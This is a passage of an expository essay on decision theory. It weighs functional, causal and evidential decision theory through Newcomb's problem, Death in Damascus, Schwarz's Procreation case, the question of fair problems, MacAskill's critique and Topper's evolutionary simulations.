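FDT never comes out behind, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as their main reason for accepting it. But the last column depends on how people are grouped. The table groups them by the theory they follow. One-boxers who point to their wealth usually group people by what they do, which reverses the result for the smoking lesion. People who refrain average $990,000 and smokers $11,000, because smokers have the lesion. Followers of EDT accept this difference as a reason to refrain, but followers of FDT don't, so they can't defend one-boxing just by saying that one-boxers are richer than two-boxers.

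Sorting by theory isn't neutral either. The table assumes that EDT's followers have the lesion as often as everyone else. In Neal's version, the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so EDT's followers would get cancer less often and do better.

### The argument from wealth

The argument for one-boxing from its results has three premises:

1. One-boxers end up richer on average than two-boxers.
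2. Anyone facing the problem can foresee this.
3. If an agent wants only money and can foresee that one choice goes with being richer, she should make that choice.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defended an argument of this kind in 2012. Two-boxers accept premises 1 and 2 but dispute premise 3. Premise 2 matters because a person who wins the lottery is richer than her neighbours without having chosen better, whereas one-boxers can tell beforehand that they will probably win.

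Two-boxers classically reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this reply to Gibbard and Harper and to a 1981 paper by Lewis. They agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. For example, a predictor might pay only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but everyone already knows that this is a bad way to choose because it does badly almost everywhere else. They think a two-boxer needs similar evidence that one-boxing is irrational before making this reply. The smoking lesion might provide that evidence against EDT, but not against FDT, which recommends smoking.

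This shows that the two-boxer's reply doesn't by itself refute one-boxing. But it doesn't establish premise 3, because decision theorists also dispute whether wealth of this kind is a sign of rationality.

The philosophers Ian Wells, Adam Bales and Dmitri Gallow have asked whether the people in the comparison had equal opportunities. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is 99 per cent accurate.

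| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 |

One-boxers are far richer overall, but nearly all of them choose when the boxes contain $1,001,000 in total, while nearly all two-boxers choose when the boxes contain only $1,000. Among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Premise 3 therefore looks doubtful if a fair comparison requires equal opportunities at the time of choice.

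A one-boxer can answer that everyone had the same opportunity before the predictor made its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent only has to predictably take one box to get the high payout. They add that she controls what she does, even though she may not control which decision procedure she has. A two-boxer considers only what is in front of her when she chooses, so the two sides still disagree about when opportunities have to be equal.

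The requirement of equal opportunity doesn't always favour CDT or count against the timeless theories. In XOR blackmail, termites are equally common among people who would pay and people who would refuse, but the payers lose more on average. This counts against EDT while meeting the requirement. Death in Damascus can provide a similar case against CDT.

### Death in Damascus

The agent who meets Death in Damascus can stay there or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* follows the reasoning of a CDT agent who is at first 90 per cent confident that she will stay. She is therefore 90 per cent confident that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. This comparison makes her more confident that she will flee, which in turn makes Aleppo look more dangerous.

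On Joyce's account, she should keep revising her beliefs until neither city looks better. If s is her confidence that she will stay, that happens when

(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1

which gives s = 0.5005. Joyce then allows her to go to either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles what she should believe at this point, but not what she should do. In the 2017 conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue that a rational agent's confidence should match how often she acts, so she would flee 49.95 per cent of the time. She dies wherever she goes, and about half the time she also wastes $1. EDT and FDT agents stay and keep it.

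The difference is much larger in Ahmed's case, where fleeing is free and a random coin costs $1. CDT agents turn down the coin and die, while people who buy it survive half the time and average $499.

This loss is hard to blame on unequal opportunities, because for every kind of agent one city is safe, the other is fatal, and the coin costs $1. A causal decision theorist can correctly point out that going straight to the safe city would be worth $1,000, which is more than the coin is worth, but without the coin the agent can be certain that she will go to the fatal city.

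Buying the coin can be worthwhile even if Death's predictions are imperfect. If he predicts people without the coin with accuracy r, they average (1 − r) × $1,000, so buying it is better when r is above 0.501. Neal argues that CDT agents would choose more or less at random in a similar problem. If they did so here and Death couldn't foresee the result, r would be close to 0.5 and the coin would be a waste of money.

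Levinstein and Soares add another case, *Death on Olympus*, which they think counts against every standard version of CDT. Going to Aleppo is free, and the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, as before.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
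| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better than the mountain, so CDT rules out climbing. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing, while an EDT or FDT agent climbs and gets $500. If Death is equally accurate about all three places, climbing pays more on average when his accuracy is above about two thirds.

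This example covers more versions of CDT than the coin does, but is closer to Newcomb's problem. When Death is waiting on Olympus, both cities are safe, so the climber has better options than the person in Aleppo and takes the worst of them. A committed two-boxer can make the same objection to her choice as to one-boxing, but not to buying the coin. The coin is therefore the better test for anyone who isn't already convinced about Newcomb's problem.

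### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would two-box in some other problem. They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem.

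By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoffs don't depend on why anyone takes one box. A predictor would be unfair if it scanned an agent's brain and left the box empty because she followed CDT. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge is also unfair, because its payoffs depend on what people would do in a different problem.

"Behaviour" has to include what the agent *would* do. A person who would refuse to pay in mechanical blackmail never gets a letter from a perfect predictor, so she benefits from a refusal she never has to make. A causal decision theorist may not agree that such a problem rewards people only for how they behave.

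Yudkowsky and Soares describe another difficulty in a footnote. A game could penalize anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. For example, the copy might choose heads or tails, and a player might win $1,000 by choosing the other side. Unless she can choose at random, an FDT agent makes the same choice as her copy and always loses. CDT and EDT agents might win. The game seems to fit the definition of a fair problem, because the rule is the same for every player and concerns only what they choose.

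They still think it is intuitively unfair. They say that comparing FDT with CDT requires looking at how a CDT agent does against a copy of a CDT agent. The twin prisoner's dilemma already works this way, since each player faces her own twin. But they don't know of a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or whether a matching problem always exists.

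This leaves the claim about fair problems hard to test. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that doing best in a class of problems is a weak argument for a theory when nobody can define the class and it isn't clear why it is interesting. He also thinks it begs the question to say that FDT does best in the classic cases, because a follower of CDT believes that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. The definition does at least exclude some bad arguments, such as rejecting CDT just because a predictor might hate its followers.

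### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case where he thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable. If he follows CDT, he reasons that his choice can't affect his own birth, so he stays childless and has a better life.

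In *Procreation*, the outcome depends on what the father did as well as on what the son does. A defender of FDT might exclude the problem as unfair for that reason, but should then exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma too, because each player's payoff there also depends on what the other does. FDT's success in the twin prisoner's dilemma is one of the main arguments for the theory.

A better reply uses a matching problem. Schwarz gives both sons a father who followed FDT, so the CDT agent benefits from a sacrifice that he refuses to make himself. Suppose instead that each father followed the same theory as his son. Say a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0.

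| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | 10 | 100 |
| Father followed the son's theory | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, the CDT father has no children, so no CDT son exists to enjoy a better life, and FDT does better.

Schwarz could answer that this is a different problem. The man in his story already exists and knows that his father followed FDT. An engineer choosing a decision theory for him alone would choose CDT, because the choice wouldn't change what his father did. FDT gives different advice because it has him suppose that FDT *in general* recommends staying childless, not just that he is disposed to, so it counts the effects of a whole group of agents deciding the same way. *Procreation* shows that an agent can do worse by following FDT when others have already followed it. Whether this makes it a fair problem that FDT loses depends on whether a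 fair comparison should keep the father the same or have him follow the same theory as his son. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition doesn't settle this.

### What "gets the most utility" means

MacAskill thinks much of the disagreement arises because people don't say what they are assessing. Moral philosophers assess acts, characters, dispositions, rules and ways of deciding. They distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether something is right, from a *decision procedure*, which people use when they choose. In chess, for example, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

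He finds several different claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper: that people who follow FDT get more utility, that FDT does better on average when people face a problem repeatedly, and that an agent should consider how she would do in situations other than her own. The transparent Newcomb problem shows how much the choice between these claims matters.

| What is assessed | Result when the agent sees two full boxes |
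|---|---|
| Her act, given what she can see | Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 |
| Her policy, before the prediction | Taking one box is better by $979,010 |
| Her way of deciding, over her whole life | It depends which predictors she meets |

Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. CDT agents do far better once a threat has arrived, and FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they receive threats. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to count this, at least where it results from the agent's own dispositions, but then which agents do better depends on the environment, since someone might offer FDT agents only bad options.

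Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hearing that a beloved daughter followed FDT would be great news, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents should hide from their children. MacAskill answers that the best theory for her depends on the facts. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. If he knew that she didn't have the gene, or knew what a long-dead predictor had put in some boxes for her, he would hope that she followed CDT. In the first case, her following EDT would be good news about whether she has the gene, but it wouldn't remove it. A parent who cared only about what a theory would cause would therefore give a different answer, so asking about a daughter doesn't avoid the original dispute.

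He adds that nobody could apply any of these theories all day. The best decision procedure for a human is probably a set of rough rules that are easy to apply.

MacAskill says that if FDT is a claim about decision procedures, it isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. Levinstein and Soares reject that interpretation in a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, saying that FDT tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. This makes FDT a rival to CDT, but it becomes harder to argue for FDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer, because the wealth comes from having a certain policy.

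MacAskill's own proposal, *global* CDT, assesses everything separately by its expected effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though being a cooperative person is the right disposition, if others can tell what sort of person the agent is or if she will play again. MacAskill denies that this makes the same thing both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different things. But global CDT assesses dispositions by what they cause, so being detected by a predictor doesn't count in a disposition's favor if the detection happened before the agent could do anything about it. Followers of FDT would say that global CDT still recommends the wrong disposition in those cases.

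Greene is much less willing to separate rationality from success. He argues that rational choices are those that reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes. Most philosophers, he says, start with axioms that seem obvious, such as that an agent should do what is best at the time of choice, and only later ask how well people who follow them do. He would reverse this order. His approach also predicts that people in varied enough circumstances will eventually move toward principles that make them successful, because other principles keep giving them bad results.

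This gives premise 3 the support it lacked, but it defines rationality in a way that two-boxers reject. Greene replies to the complaint that this is just a matter of words. On his account, we can use rationality to explain why one person does better than another with equally accurate beliefs. If a rational person can predictably do worse, as two-boxers hold, rationality doesn't explain much about who succeeds.

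### An evolutionary simulation

Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares the theories by simulating populations in which agents who earn more are more likely to reproduce and agents who earn less are more likely to die. In each generation, the program replaces 1 per cent of the population and changes another 0.1 per cent to a random type.

In one simulation, 10,000 agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 750 generations. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third always cooperated. Before each game, an agent received a signal that correctly identified its partner's type 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal identified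 their partner as another FDT agent.

In the first generation, FDT agents had an expected payoff of 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT came to dominate the population, even when CDT agents started with a large majority, although it needed mutations to get established. When the signal was at most 60 per cent accurate, FDT agents always defected, as CDT agents did, and had no advantage. They began to take over at around 65 per cent.

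These results are less favourable to FDT than they look. Agents learned from the signal which theory their partner followed, but not what she would do. FDT agents therefore defected against most of the unconditional cooperators, who would have cooperated with them. The game also rewarded agents for the theory they followed, so it wasn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. A group of agents with no decision theory could have done as well as the FDT agents by cooperating with anyone who had the right label.

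Topper's other main simulation used the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents split evenly between CDT and FDT. The boxes held 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor was 99 per cent accurate. FDT quickly took over, unsurprisingly, since one-boxers average 9,910 per round and two-boxers 1,100. Topper then chose the payoffs and the accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above 0.5. FDT took over quickly in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689.

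Like the computer experiment by Aryal and colleagues, Topper's simulation confirms the arithmetic. It shows that one-boxers outbreed two-boxers when predictors reward one-boxing, which no causal decision theorist denies. It also assesses an agent's way of deciding over many rounds, so it can't refute the view that rationality is about the individual act. Topper left EDT out because of its problems and its unpopularity. EDT agents would have done as badly as CDT agents in the transparent Newcomb problem. But in the prisoner's dilemma, they would have had much the same reason as FDT agents to cooperate with their own kind, so the simulation doesn't show that FDT has an advantage over EDT there.

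Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation without FDT, by making people care about one another. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cared about others. With Topper's payoffs, an agent who valued her partner's points as much as her own would always cooperate, because cooperating raises their combined score by 3 whatever the partner does. But unconditional cooperators did worst in the simulation, so Schwarz's agents would have to care mainly about people who cared about them, and they too would need some way of recognising each other.

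### Axioms and opinion

Decision theorists compare theories by more than their results. Schwarz points out that standard theories also rest on *representation theorems*, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain basic conditions acts as though she were maximising expected utility. A defender of such a theory can then ask an opponent which condition he rejects.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem Joyce proved in 1999 covers FDT as well as CDT and EDT. In their view, the theorem leaves open how an agent should imagine the results of her options, and the three theories differ only on this. Schwarz doubts that the theorem covers FDT, for two reasons. It requires the agent's probabilities to remain consistent when she supposes that she performs an act, but an FDT agent supposes something mathematically false. It also requires that she perform the act in the situation she imagines.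 When an FDT agent considers refusing to pay a blackmailer, she mostly imagines never receiving the threat, so she has nothing to refuse. If Schwarz is right, FDT lacks the support that the theorem gives CDT and EDT, though this may not matter to someone who cares only about results.

Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey found more two-boxers than one-boxers among philosophers, but its question about Newcomb's problem can't distinguish supporters of EDT from supporters of FDT, since both take one box. Distinguishing them would require a question about a case such as Parfit's hitchhiker or XOR blackmail.
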